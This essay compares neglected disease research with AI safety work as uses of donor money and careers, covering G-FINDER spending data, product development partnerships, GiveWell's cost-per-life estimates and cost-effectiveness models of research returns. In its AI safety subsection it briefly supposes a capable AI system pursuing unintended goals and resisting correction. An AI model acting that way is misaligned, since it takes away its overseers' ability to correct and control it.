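# Neglected disease research and AI safety as competing uses of altruistic resources

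## The two causes and how their results are counted

Neglected disease research develops drugs, vaccines, diagnostic tests and mosquito controls for illnesses that mostly affect people in poor countries. AI safety work tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Both fields appeal to donors and graduates who want to do as much good as they can, but each dollar or year of work can go to only one of them. A donor with $1 million could fund part of a tuberculosis drug trial or a few AI safety researchers for a few years. A biologist finishing a doctorate could look for new malaria drug targets or test whether AI models would help someone make a pathogen.

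### Neglected disease research

The working list of neglected diseases comes from G-FINDER, a yearly survey of research spending. Young, Bekele and colleagues (2020), in *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*, give its three tests for inclusion: the disease falls disproportionately on developing countries, patients need a new or better product, and the commercial market is too small to attract private research. The organisers apply the tests to products as well as diseases. HIV is on the list, but Young and colleagues counted a new HIV drug only if it was a version meant for developing countries, such as a formulation for children, because other HIV drugs can find buyers in rich countries. Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024 Executive Summary* (2025) puts global spending on this research at $4.17 billion in 2023.

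The work starts with basic research on the organism and how it spreads. Giving What We Can's *Medical Research* (2015) cites the sequencing of a malaria parasite's genome in 2002, which helped other researchers see how they might build drugs against it. Developers then look for a candidate drug or vaccine and test it in the laboratory and in animals. If the results are good enough, they test it in people. Phase I trials check safety in a small group, phase II trials test for signs that the product works and help find the right dose, and phase III trials measure the effect in a large group. A regulator then decides whether to approve the product, and safety studies continue after that.

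For most diseases, companies pay for the expensive late trials and earn the money back from sales. This doesn't work when the patients are poor. One example is sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection that tsetse flies carry in Africa. Doctors got the drug melarsoprol in 1949. It was dangerous and sometimes failed, but regulators took another 41 years to register eflornithine for the late stage of the disease, and eflornithine came into full use, as part of a combination, 19 years after that. An article on the disease, *Product Development Partnerships*, blames a failure of both the market and public policy, since companies had little reason to invest in an illness that affected only poor and marginalised communities.

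Governments do not fill the gap either. Giving What We Can explains that knowledge about a parasite is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A country that pays for the research captures only a small part of the benefit, so a government looking after its own citizens will spend too little on it. Patents let a company charge for an idea for some years, but this helps only where buyers have money. Giving What We Can cites a count in which 16 of the 1,393 drugs released between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. The same report gives 26 approvals for 2000 to 2009, after interest in the field had revived.

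Product development partnerships (PDPs) are the main institutional answer to this problem. A PDP is a non-profit that runs the development of a drug, vaccine or test, mostly with money from governments and foundations and with companies and universities as partners. WHO's *Product Development Partnerships (PDPs)* traces the model to a 1994 conference at Bellagio, which the Rockefeller Foundation held to speed up work on an HIV vaccine. Well-known PDPs include Medicines for Malaria Venture, the TB Alliance and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), whose activities run from drug discovery through clinical trials to registration and access. Because donors have already paid for the research, the price of the finished medicine does not have to cover it. *WIPO Re:Search* treats this separation of price from research cost as the model's defining feature.

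By 2023, product development partnerships (PDPs) had won approval for 79 products, according to *Orchestrating faster access to products of non-profit R&D*, a case study of a tuberculosis regimen. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* credits them with the first drug for highly drug-resistant tuberculosis and an oral cure for all stages of sleeping sickness. *Collaborations between product development partnerships and the World Health Organization* (Helble, Kuchenmüller and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that PDP products have benefited about 2.4 billion people. Several of these authors work at PDPs, and a count of people reached does not show how many would otherwise have died. Approval also does not guarantee use. PDPs concentrated on development, and according to *Orchestrating faster access*, it was unclear who would then get the medicines to patients.

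Delivering existing products is separate from researching new ones, though donors often count both as global health. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, recommends four delivery programmes in *Our Top Charities*. One hands out bed nets, which already exist and which many good studies show to work. A donor who funds research is paying for a chance at a product that does not exist yet. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) makes the same distinction and excludes programme delivery, advocacy and routine disease surveillance from the G-FINDER totals. It also excludes studies of how best to roll out existing tools, which Giving What We Can counted as medical research. The G-FINDER definition is narrower, and it is the one that matches the published spending figures.

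### AI safety work

The worst harm that AI safety work aims to prevent is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People in the field worry mainly that a very capable system might pursue goals its developers never intended and resist correction, or that people might use such a system to do something terrible, such as design a pandemic pathogen or seize power. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no death statistics like those behind GiveWell's figure of around 600,000 malaria deaths a year. Estimates of the size of the problem rest on argument, experiments with present systems and expert judgement.

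AI safety work falls into technical research, policy work and training. Technical researchers try to build systems that reliably do what their developers intend, study what goes on inside a model, test models for dangerous abilities and design safeguards that would hold even if a model misbehaved. Policy staff draft laws and safety standards, and study how companies and states could coordinate. Other groups run fellowships and courses that bring new people into the field. AI companies do some of this work and non-profits do much of the rest. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a guide for donors by a writer who has helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has separate headings for non-technical AI research and education, for mathematics and decision theory, and for organisations that pass money on to others. None of this work ends in a dated event,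 like a drug approval, after which someone could start to count the lives saved.

### Counting the good done

Health economists measure illness and early death together in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, and the total for a person is

DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with the illness × its disability weight)

where the weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who lives ten years with an illness of weight 0.2 and then dies 30 years early loses 10 × 0.2 + 30 = 32 DALYs. Giving What We Can chose the measure because it dominates health policy and because data on disease burdens already come in it, while admitting that it omits education, income, family and security. AI safety has no such data, and its advocates more often speak of lives or of the probability of a catastrophe.

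Most research fails, and most safety work may make no difference, so both fields also need a way to value a chance of success. Expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For vaccines against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, where existing methods have not produced suitable products, Young and colleagues assume that 5% of candidates get through phase II and 40% of those get through phase III. A candidate entering phase II has a 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% chance of passing both. If success would save a million lives, the candidate is worth 20,000 expected lives, even though it has a 98% chance of saving nobody.

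The 2% figure is uncertain. The Gates Foundation provided the two rates from roughly 10 to 25 data points each, and 5% of so few cases is about one success, so one more or one fewer would change the answer a great deal. For complex vaccines of a more familiar kind, the same model uses 22% and 64%, which gives about 14%. An expected value for AI safety has the same form, but nobody has even ten past cases from which to estimate the probability.

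Average value also differs from marginal value. Average value is the good done by all the money so far divided by the amount, and marginal value is the good done by the next dollar. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary bed net programme. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average cost is about $6,700 per life saved, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million has been raised pays $8,000.

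Averages for research can mislead far more than this. Young and colleagues report that the March of Dimes, an American charity, put about $26 million into the polio vaccine, and that routine vaccination has since saved a net total of around $180 billion in treatment costs in the United States alone. That is an average return for a project already known to have succeeded. A donor deciding today needs to know the expected value of an additional dollar, including the chance that the research fails. Giving What We Can set out to estimate this and found that most published studies estimate something else.

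### The yardstick: what it costs to save a life

GiveWell's top charities are a benchmark for both causes, because a donor who is unsure about either can pay for bed nets or malaria medicine instead. The current figures for these charities are weighted averages over the grants GiveWell directed from 2022 to 2024, with the cost per life saved rounded up to the nearest $500.

| Programme | Charity | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
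| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $2 per child | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | New Incentives | $146 per infant | $4,500 |
| Bed nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $6 per net | $5,500 |

The gap between a $7 treatment and a $4,000 life puzzles many donors. Most of the children who get the medicine would have lived anyway. GiveWell (2024) works through the sum for one cheaper-than-average grant in Nigeria, where it estimated that $3,000 saves a life:

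1. A monthly course of malaria medicine costs about $1.37 to deliver, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses.
2. Children need 4.4 courses on average to get through the malaria season, so the money protects 498 of them.
3. Without the medicine, 4.1 children would die of malaria in a year. (This includes some older, untreated children, who also benefit because the medicine reduces transmission.)
4. About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, would come in the season when the medicine protects.
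5. The medicine prevents 46% of them, which makes 1.3 lives saved.
6. GiveWell lowers this to 1.0, because it expects other funders to respond to the grant by moving some of their money elsewhere.

The 46% comes from academic studies of the medicine, and GiveWell calls the evidence for this programme exceptionally strong. It calls the seasonal share a rough estimate, and the last step depends on a guess about how other funders behave. The cost per life saved also varies a lot by location. For two grants for the same programme in March 2024, GiveWell estimated about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. It also expects costs to rise as the best opportunities are funded.

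At the table's prices, $1 million saves between about 180 and 290 lives. A round figure of $5,000 per life gives 200, which can serve as a common threshold for both causes. To meet it, a disease research project has to save at least 200 expected lives per $1 million, or do an equal amount of good by preventing illness. If a young child's death counts as 60 lost years of healthy life, $5,000 per life is about $83 per DALY, close to the rough $100 that Giving What We Can used for its recommended charities in 2015. For AI safety, with about 8 billion people alive, saving 200 expected lives corresponds to lowering the probability of human extinction by one in 40 million. This AI safety figure counts only people now living and ignores every other effect.

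This is the cost of a fairly safe option, and GiveWell thinks donors who accept more risk can do better. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* describes its All Grants Fund, which also supports newer and less proven programmes, as the highest-impact use of additional money as a whole, although GiveWell is often less certain about the individual grants.

### How the two causes came to be compared

GiveWell began in 2007 by comparing charities, mostly in health and poverty. In 2011 it started a project to look for giving opportunities that lacked the evidence needed for such comparisons, such as scientific research and the prevention of global catastrophes. A cost per life saved was rarely available in these areas, so the staff ranked whole causes on three factors: how large the problem is, how few resources it already gets, and how much progress more resources would bring. The project became the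 foundation Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that began in Oxford in 2011, used much the same factors, which it called scale, neglectedness and tractability, to assess which problem a graduate should work on. It came to rank risks from advanced AI first. Giving What We Can also used the three factors in its report on medical research, where it opened its case for tropical disease research by calling the field neglected, important and tractable.

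These organisations belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. The movement never settled on one cause, and its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, supports both. Its *Science and Global Health R&D* reports over $550 million in grants, although that sum includes basic science not specific to neglected diseases. Coefficient Giving has also been a leading funder of AI safety since the mid-2010s. It also funds the programmes GiveWell recommends, which serve as the benchmark. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), it added $175 million to the more than $1 billion it had already committed to them.

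## How scale, tractability and neglectedness combine

At first GiveWell and 80,000 Hours rated scale, tractability and neglectedness informally. The ratings become a formula if each factor is a ratio and the ratios multiply to the quantity a donor wants, which is the good done by an extra dollar. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* builds them in this way:

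Scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved

Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because "% of the problem solved" cancels between scale and tractability, and "% increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness.

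Suppose that ending a disease would save 100,000 lives, so solving each 1% of the problem saves 1,000. Research on the disease costs $100 million a year, and every 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it saves 1,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 100 lives, half as many as at the benchmark of $5,000 per life. If the field spent only $25 million a year and nothing else changed, the same $1 million would be a 4% increase and would save 400 lives.

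Tractability is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. 80,000 Hours used to score it qualitatively, as "solvability", and then redefined it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. That share might be 10% to 100% where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two points represent a tenfold difference, then adds the scores to avoid multiplying very large and very small numbers. A field that receives $10 million a year gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion gets 4. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by at least 4 points, a hundredfold difference in effectiveness, and considers a gap of 3 or less a close call. When the scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, 80,000 Hours does not believe the result, because it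 may just come from a mistake.

The scores also depend on how different kinds of good are weighed against each other. In the published rubric, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.01% counts the same as saving 10 million years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain, and they depend heavily on how much a donor values people not yet born.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

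The three-factor formula is true by definition, whatever the returns to spending look like, but it helps only if someone can estimate tractability without already knowing what an extra dollar would achieve. Solving 10% of a research problem is also hard to define, since the work may yield nothing until somebody finds the answer. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on this difficulty in a series of essays he began in 2014.

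Cotton-Barratt gives each problem a difficulty D, the total spending needed to solve it. Spending achieves nothing until the total reaches D, at which point it achieves the whole benefit. Nobody knows D in advance, and for some problems nobody knows it even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test for such problems, he suggests that no tenfold range of costs should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

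Beliefs this vague form a broad, low hump on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the cost by ten. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat box that runs from x, the lowest plausible cost of a solution, to y, the highest. The actual cost, D, is then as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $100 million and $1 billion, provided both ranges are inside the box.

The width of the box is ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. By the time total spending reaches z, the field has covered ln(z/x) of that width. So

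chance of success by z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

If x is $1 million and y is $1 billion, raising total spending from $10 million to $20 million adds ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000, or 10 percentage points. Raising it from $100 million to $200 million adds the same 10 points but takes ten times as much money. Returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending buys the same expected progress, so each dollar buys less than the one before.

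The slope of this curve is the chance of success that one more dollar buys, which is 1 ÷ (z ln(y/x)). But a field that has spent z without success has learned that D is greater than z. Cutting off everything below z leaves a box that is only ln(y/z) wide, so the next dollar has a somewhat better chance:

chance from the next dollar = 1 ÷ (z ln(y/z))

After $100 million of failed work in the example, the next $1 million has a 0.43% chance of solving the problem.

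A problem may also remain unsolved when total spending reaches y. If p is the probability that someone solves it by then, the chance that the next dollar solves it is p ÷ (z ln(y/z)). Cotton-Barratt shortens this to k/z, where k = p ÷ ln(y/z).

The box is crude, but the division by z does not depend on it. Somebody who claims to know nothing about the size of the problem would use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high difficulties. The next dollar then has a chance α/z of solving the problem, where α sets how thick the tail is. The model fails when something is known about the difficulty. For example, a task may have a predictable part that costs a fixed amount, so the first dollars have no chance of finishing it. Drug development has such a part, because someone has to pay for the late trials however cheap the discovery was. There may also be a slow but certain method,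 which limits how hard the problem can be.

### From a chance of success to the value of a dollar

Somebody will probably solve a solvable research problem eventually, so extra money mainly makes the solution come sooner. Cotton-Barratt first works out the value of this speed-up for a foundation that pays for all the work on a problem.

The foundation can spend a dollar this year, or invest it at a real interest rate i and spend it next year. Spending it now adds a chance k/z of having the solution a year earlier. If B is the benefit of having the solution for one more year, the expected gain is

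kB/z

and the gain from waiting is i. The foundation should go on spending until the two are equal, which happens when z = kB/i. With i at 3% and k at 1/15, that is when total spending has reached about twice the yearly benefit.

The three factors reappear in kB/z, where B is the scale of the problem, k is its tractability and 1/z is its neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce them, and he takes the match as some evidence that the informal method is sound. The match is evidence only where returns are roughly logarithmic, because the 1/z comes from that assumption.

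Most donors join a field in which others already spend R a year. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the others do not change their plans in response. If they spend $5 billion a year, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by one five-billionth of a year, or about six thousandths of a second. That is worth a lot if a year with the solution is worth a trillion dollars. The derivation has four steps:

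1. Spending grows at a steady rate f, so that in year n the field spends R(1 + f)ⁿ. Total spending grows at the same rate.
2. Total spending therefore takes N = ln(y/z) ÷ ln(1 + f) years to get from z to y. Each of those years covers an equal stretch of the logarithmic scale, so the chance of a solution is p/N in every year.
3. If the solution would have come in year n, the extra dollar brings it forward by 1 ÷ (R(1 + f)ⁿ) years, a gain of B ÷ (R(1 + f)ⁿ). B is the present value of one year with the solution, and Cotton-Barratt takes it to be the same in every year.
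4. Multiply the gain in each year by p/N and add up the years. When f is small and y is many times z, the sum of the terms 1 ÷ (1 + f)ⁿ is about 1/f, while N is about ln(y/z) ÷ f. The growth rate cancels.

What remains is

value of an extra dollar = pB ÷ (R ln(y/z))

In his example, nuclear fusion, he puts annual spending R at $5 billion and the annual benefit B at $1,000 billion. He gives a 50% chance of success (p = 0.5) by the time total spending is 100 times what it is today, so ln(y/z) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6. An extra dollar is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

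All four inputs are round guesses, and some affect the answer much more than others. If success might take 10,000 times the spending so far instead of 100 times, the answer falls only from $22 to $11, because the logarithm of 10,000 is twice that of 100. Dividing either the benefit or the chance of success by ten lowers the answer to $2.20. Cotton-Barratt thinks his modelling assumptions mostly introduce an error of no more than a factor of two or three, but that excludes errors in the inputs. He uses the $22 only to argue that fusion may deserve more money and a more careful calculation.

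Solving the problem also brings a smaller gain, because it frees money that others would have spent on it. Cotton-Barratt estimates this gain at pVf ÷ (i ln(y/z)), where V is how useful the donor expects the freed money to be relative to money the donor controls. If V is 0.8 and f equals i, this adds about 9 cents to the $22.

Max Dalton later applied the method to research on neglected diseases. The steady growth in step 1 is a strong assumption for any problem, and it would fail if AI systems came to do much of the research.

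### Past spending and present spending

The lone foundation's formula divides by z, all the money the field has ever spent. The formula for a donor who joins others divides by R, what the field spends in a year. In a field that has always grown at a steady rate, the two are linked:

z = R ÷ (1 − 1/(1 + f))

which is close to R/f when growth is slow. They can still rank two fields very differently. Imagine two fields that each spend $200 million a year. One has grown by 3% a year and has spent $6.9 billion in total. The other has grown by 50% a year and has spent $600 million. Judged by present spending they are equally neglected, but judged by past spending the fast-growing field is eleven times more neglected.

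Researchers in a young, fast-growing field have tried few ideas, so a dollar spent there now has a better chance of paying for the one that works. But other people will soon have the money to try the same ideas, so the dollar brings success forward by less time. In Cotton-Barratt's calculation these effects cancel, so the growth rate drops out, leaving only R. They cancel only if the growth continues. If spending fell back, the field would take a long time to try the remaining ideas, and an extra dollar today would save more time than the formula gives.

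The formula also needs to change if the problem has a deadline, as AI safety may. A method for controlling a dangerous AI system is worth little if it comes after the catastrophe. The gain from an extra dollar is the added chance of a solution in time, multiplied by the harm the solution would prevent. In the box model, that added chance is p ÷ (Z ln(y/z)), where Z is the field's total spending by the deadline. If a field has spent $600 million and that total grows by 50% a year, it will reach $4.6 billion in five years. A donor who used today's total for Z would overstate the added chance more than sevenfold.

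### Logarithmic returns in whole fields

Neglected disease research and AI safety each contain many problems, and some will turn out to be easy. Cotton-Barratt argues that such fields should have roughly logarithmic returns too. The argument assumes that the difficulties of the problems are spread evenly over several factors of ten, and that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones. There are then about as many problems that cost around $10 million to solve as problems that cost around $1 million. Researchers who start with the easiest problems will get similar benefits from the two groups, but will spend ten times as much on the second.

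Returns can diminish roughly logarithmically even when a field doesn't know exactly which problems are easy. In one spreadsheet test, Cotton-Barratt modelled a field working on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. When total spending rose from 200 units to 1,000, the return on an extra unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns.

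Real fields fit the pattern loosely. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should rise in a straight line. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher's *Scientific Progress* (1978), which reported that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have also risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing spending, though Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear how much of this comes from a shortage of easy discoveries rather than other causes.

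Returns may diminish more slowly in a young field. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones. Quadrupling a field's resources cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter under logarithmic returns, but only to a half under square-root returns. If this pattern holds for AI safety, which is a new field, its recent growth has reduced the value of extra money by less than the standard formula implies. However, Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of leading contributors is only a rough measure of progress.

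### How much tractability can vary

If tractability differed little between problems, a donor could mostly ignore it and compare scale and neglectedness. Thomas Kwa argues for roughly this in his 2022 post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. He starts with a conversation in which one person thinks cause A is 300 times larger than cause B, and another replies that A might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks the reply is a much stronger claim than it seems.

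Kwa assumes logarithmic returns and a baseline problem with a 10% chance of being solved with each doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable gains only 1% per doubling, so it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach an expected 10%. Kwa finds this implausibly slow for most solvable problems. He thinks that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question in mathematics. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such opportunities are rare among problems that are also large and neglected. Most problems therefore fall within ten times of the baseline either way, a hundredfold range. 80,000 Hours' scoring allows a ten-thousandfold range for tractability, a millionfold for neglectedness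 and a hundred-millionfold for scale.

Cotton-Barratt's box gives similar results as long as success is reasonably likely. In his model, doubling total spending solves the problem with probability p ln 2 ÷ ln(y/z):

| Chance of success by the end of the box (p) | Total spending at the end of the box, compared with today (y/z) | Chance that the next doubling solves the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
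| 90% | 10 times | 27% |
| 50% | 100 times | 7.5% |
| 50% | 1 million times | 2.5% |
| 5% | 100 times | 0.75% |
| 0.1% | 100 times | 0.015% |

Guesses about how much more money a solution might need barely affect the range of tractability. The range widens only when even large enough resources would be unlikely to solve the problem, so Kwa's argument depends on his judgement that they probably would. A donor can doubt that judgement without contradicting the arithmetic, but needs a reason to do so.

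Kwa himself gives several such reasons. One is that some problems are linear. Clearing a huge pile of rubbish from a yard costs about the same per load from start to finish, so it makes no difference how much others have already spent. Cash transfers to very poor people are nearly linear as long as many people still need them. For linear problems, the donor should ignore neglectedness and estimate the good done per dollar directly, as GiveWell does for bed nets.

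Other problems have thresholds. A reader of Kwa's post gives the example of a COVID vaccine at the start of the pandemic, when nobody had yet spent anything on one. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have given the world an appreciable chance of making a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Logarithmic returns describe what to expect when one knows nothing about a problem's structure, but everyone knew something about the structure of this one. Early money can still do good below a threshold if it attracts later money, though in the COVID case much more was obviously coming anyway. A small grant for a neglected disease may produce a promising compound, but patients gain nothing unless somebody later pays for the trials.

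A third group contains problems that nobody knows how to start solving. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, despite the rewards for success, because they had no way to begin. The laws of physics may also rule teleportation out, in which case p is zero.

People disagree about whether AI safety belongs with these problems. One respondent to Kwa cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, which saw no promising approach to the core problem. Another respondent agrees that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) may be unusually hard, because researchers first had to build a new field, but still expects a whole field to be less likely to get stuck than one person. Someone who agrees with the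 institute can reject the hundredfold range for AI alignment and still accept it for malaria vaccines.

### Neglect as a sign of intractability

A problem may have a small budget because scientists, companies and officials looked at it and had good reasons to leave. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts in some way for almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. On this view, a small budget should raise a problem's neglectedness score but lower its tractability score, and the two effects may cancel out.

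Neglect can also mean that there is nobody to fund. One reader of Kwa's post investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors but gave up because no organisations worked on it. A donor could pay to start some, but the first dollars would probably not do the most good, as they should if returns are logarithmic. The same reader imagines a brilliant plan to cut air pollution in China that a donor cannot support because of rules on foreign funding.

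The usual reply is that markets and governments ignore many problems for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Future people, for example, have neither money nor votes. For such cases, 80,000 Hours offers the rule of thumb that someone who cares about a group X times as much as the average person does should expect to do about X times as much good, by their own standards, by working for that group. This is because most people value the results less, so society leaves good opportunities untouched.

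The reason a problem is neglected matters more than how neglected it is. Patients' poverty is a good explanation for neglected diseases, since it would keep companies away even from an easy cure. These diseases may still be hard to treat as well. AI safety benefits people worldwide and perhaps future generations, so no single company or government has enough reason to pay for it. Some researchers also stayed away because they doubted that anyone could do useful work on systems that did not yet exist, but that reason has weakened as AI systems have become capable enough to experiment on.

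### Mistakes in applying the formula

Many inflated results come from measuring the three factors on different versions of a problem. A donor might take the whole burden of malaria as the scale but count only vaccine research as the resources, though bed nets and medicines reduce the same burden. Likewise, someone might measure the scale of AI safety by every catastrophe AI could cause, but its resources by the salaries of people who call themselves safety researchers. Regulators, security teams and engineers who make ordinary products more reliable also lower some of those risks. For this reason, 80,000 Hours tells readers to assess scale and neglectedness together. It usually counts only direct work as resources and lowers the tractability score where other people's indirect work already produces much of the progress.

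Some approaches cannot solve the whole problem, however much funding they receive. A vaccine that protects half of those who get it will not end a disease by itself, and technical research on controlling AI systems will not stop every person who wants to misuse one. A donor who measures scale by the whole problem will therefore count benefits that the work cannot produce.

Kwa's hundredfold range makes this mistake worse. Suppose a laboratory working on a drug for sleeping sickness redefines its goal as ending all parasitic disease, including diseases that nobody knows how to treat, and that this raises the scale 1,000 times. If the added diseases get almost no money, neglectedness hardly changes, and under Kwa's range tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100. The laboratory looks ten times better, although it will spend the next dollar on the same drug. Broad, vaguely defined causes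 gain the most from this mistake, and "making the arrival of advanced AI go well" is broader than any one disease.

Multiplying a problem's average scale by its average tractability can give the wrong answer even when both averages are right. Suppose a donor thinks two views of a danger are equally likely. On the first view, the danger threatens a million lives and a project has a 0.1% chance of preventing it. On the second, it threatens 1,000 lives and the project has a 99% chance. The average number of lives at risk is 500,500 and the average chance of success is about 50%, which multiply to roughly 250,000 lives saved. But the project would save an expected 1,000 lives on the first view and 990 on the second, so the correct average is 995. Multiplying the averages overstates the benefit because the danger is large only on the view where the project is nearly useless. Estimates for AI safety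 that multiply averages have this weakness if the futures in which AI is most dangerous are also those in which present research helps least.

When a donor has a specific project in mind, it is often better to estimate the project's result directly than to estimate scale, tractability and neglectedness separately. GiveWell did not need to know the world's total spending on malaria for its calculation on malaria medicine in Nigeria. For AI safety or vaccine research, a donor can similarly estimate what 30 more researchers would probably produce in three years. The estimate will be uncertain, but it is easier to check than a guess at how much of "AI risk" a doubling of resources would remove.

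Another mistake is to count neglect more than once. A problem may still be large, and may have easy openings, because nobody has worked on it. A donor who gives it high marks for scale, tractability and neglectedness on these grounds is counting the same fact three times.

Neglectedness is a reason to choose neglected disease research or AI safety only when combined with scale and tractability. Supporters of both causes point out how little money their field gets, but this affects only how large a percentage increase a given sum provides. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year and a 0.1% increase for one that spends $1 billion. The smaller field's hundredfold advantage disappears if its problem is a hundredth the size of the other's, or if doubling its resources would solve a hundredth as large a share of its problem.

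A donor can also make almost anything look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. If no charity works in a certain village, spending there is zero and its neglectedness is infinite, but protecting a child there from malaria costs about as much as in the next village.

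## How much money and how many people each field has

How neglected a field is depends on what it already spends. The spending figure for neglected diseases comes from G-FINDER, whose records go back to 2007. The AI safety figure comes from a rougher source, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where people post project proposals for donors to fund. Manifund describes many of the bulletin's numbers as best guesses from public information.

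### Who pays for neglected disease research

Governments paid 63% of the $4.17 billion spent on neglected disease research in 2023, or about $2.6 billion. Impact Global Health reports that this was their lowest share on record, mostly because of cuts in the United States. Philanthropists gave $929 million, their second-highest amount on record, and companies paid most of the remaining $0.6 billion. According to Impact Global Health, the Gates Foundation supplied 83% of the philanthropic money, which is about $770 million, or nearly a fifth of the total spent.

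Most of the money goes to three diseases.

| Research area | Funding in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| HIV | $1,269 million |
| Tuberculosis | $806 million |
| Malaria | about $700 million |
| All other listed diseases together | about $700 million |
| Work not tied to one disease | about $700 million |

The last three rows are estimates from rounded shares. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria received about two-thirds of the total and 80% of the money that funders assigned to a particular disease.

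Even the best-funded diseases can receive less than governments have promised. According to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025), countries agreed at the United Nations in 2023 to spend $5 billion a year on tuberculosis research, but actual spending is 16% of that. Such a target doesn't show what the missing money would achieve.

At the other end of the list, six diseases each got less than $2.5 million in 2023: leptospirosis, scabies, Buruli ulcer, mycetoma, yaws and trachoma. Mycetoma is a chronic infection that destroys skin, muscle and bone, usually in the foot. Trachoma is a bacterial eye infection that can cause blindness, and research on it received nothing that year. A single grant can greatly change totals this small. In October 2026 the GHIT Fund, based in Tokyo, announced $2.9 million for a trachoma test (*Total Investment of Approx.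 USD 6.8 Million in Product Development for Malaria*, 2026), more than any of the six diseases received in 2023.

Total funding for neglected disease research peaked in 2018 and was nearly $650 million lower by 2023, after adjustment for inflation. It fell by almost $97 million in 2024, the third yearly fall in a row, according to *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026), a policy paper from the global health non-profit PATH. This puts the 2024 total at roughly $4.1 billion, which is approximate because each edition of the funding survey uses its own year's dollars.

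Companies have cut back more than the field as a whole. Their spending fell from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks*. DNDi had 15 pharmaceutical partners in 2015 and now has five. When a partner leaves, a project also loses resources that do not appear in a budget, such as access to the company's compound collection and its specialists.

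### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The 2024 figures predate the largest recent disruption to funding. In January 2025 the US government paused foreign aid for 90 days, and in February it announced cuts aimed at South Africa. In May the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of health research in the United States, stopped American grantees from passing money to foreign partners under new and renewed grants. Spotlight's *SAMRC Rolls Out Rescue Grants* describes the effect on South Africa, which had received more direct NIH funding than any other foreign country. The South African Medical Research Council relied on US agencies for 28% of its budget. By August 2025 it had raised about 600 million rand to rescue projects, two-thirds of it from South Africa's treasury.

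Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026) describes a near-complete withdrawal of US government support, but research did somewhat better, at least in South Africa. Spotlight reports that US officials softened some rules, and in June 2025 the NIH opened a temporary way to fund human trials already under way. Many projects continued or restarted.

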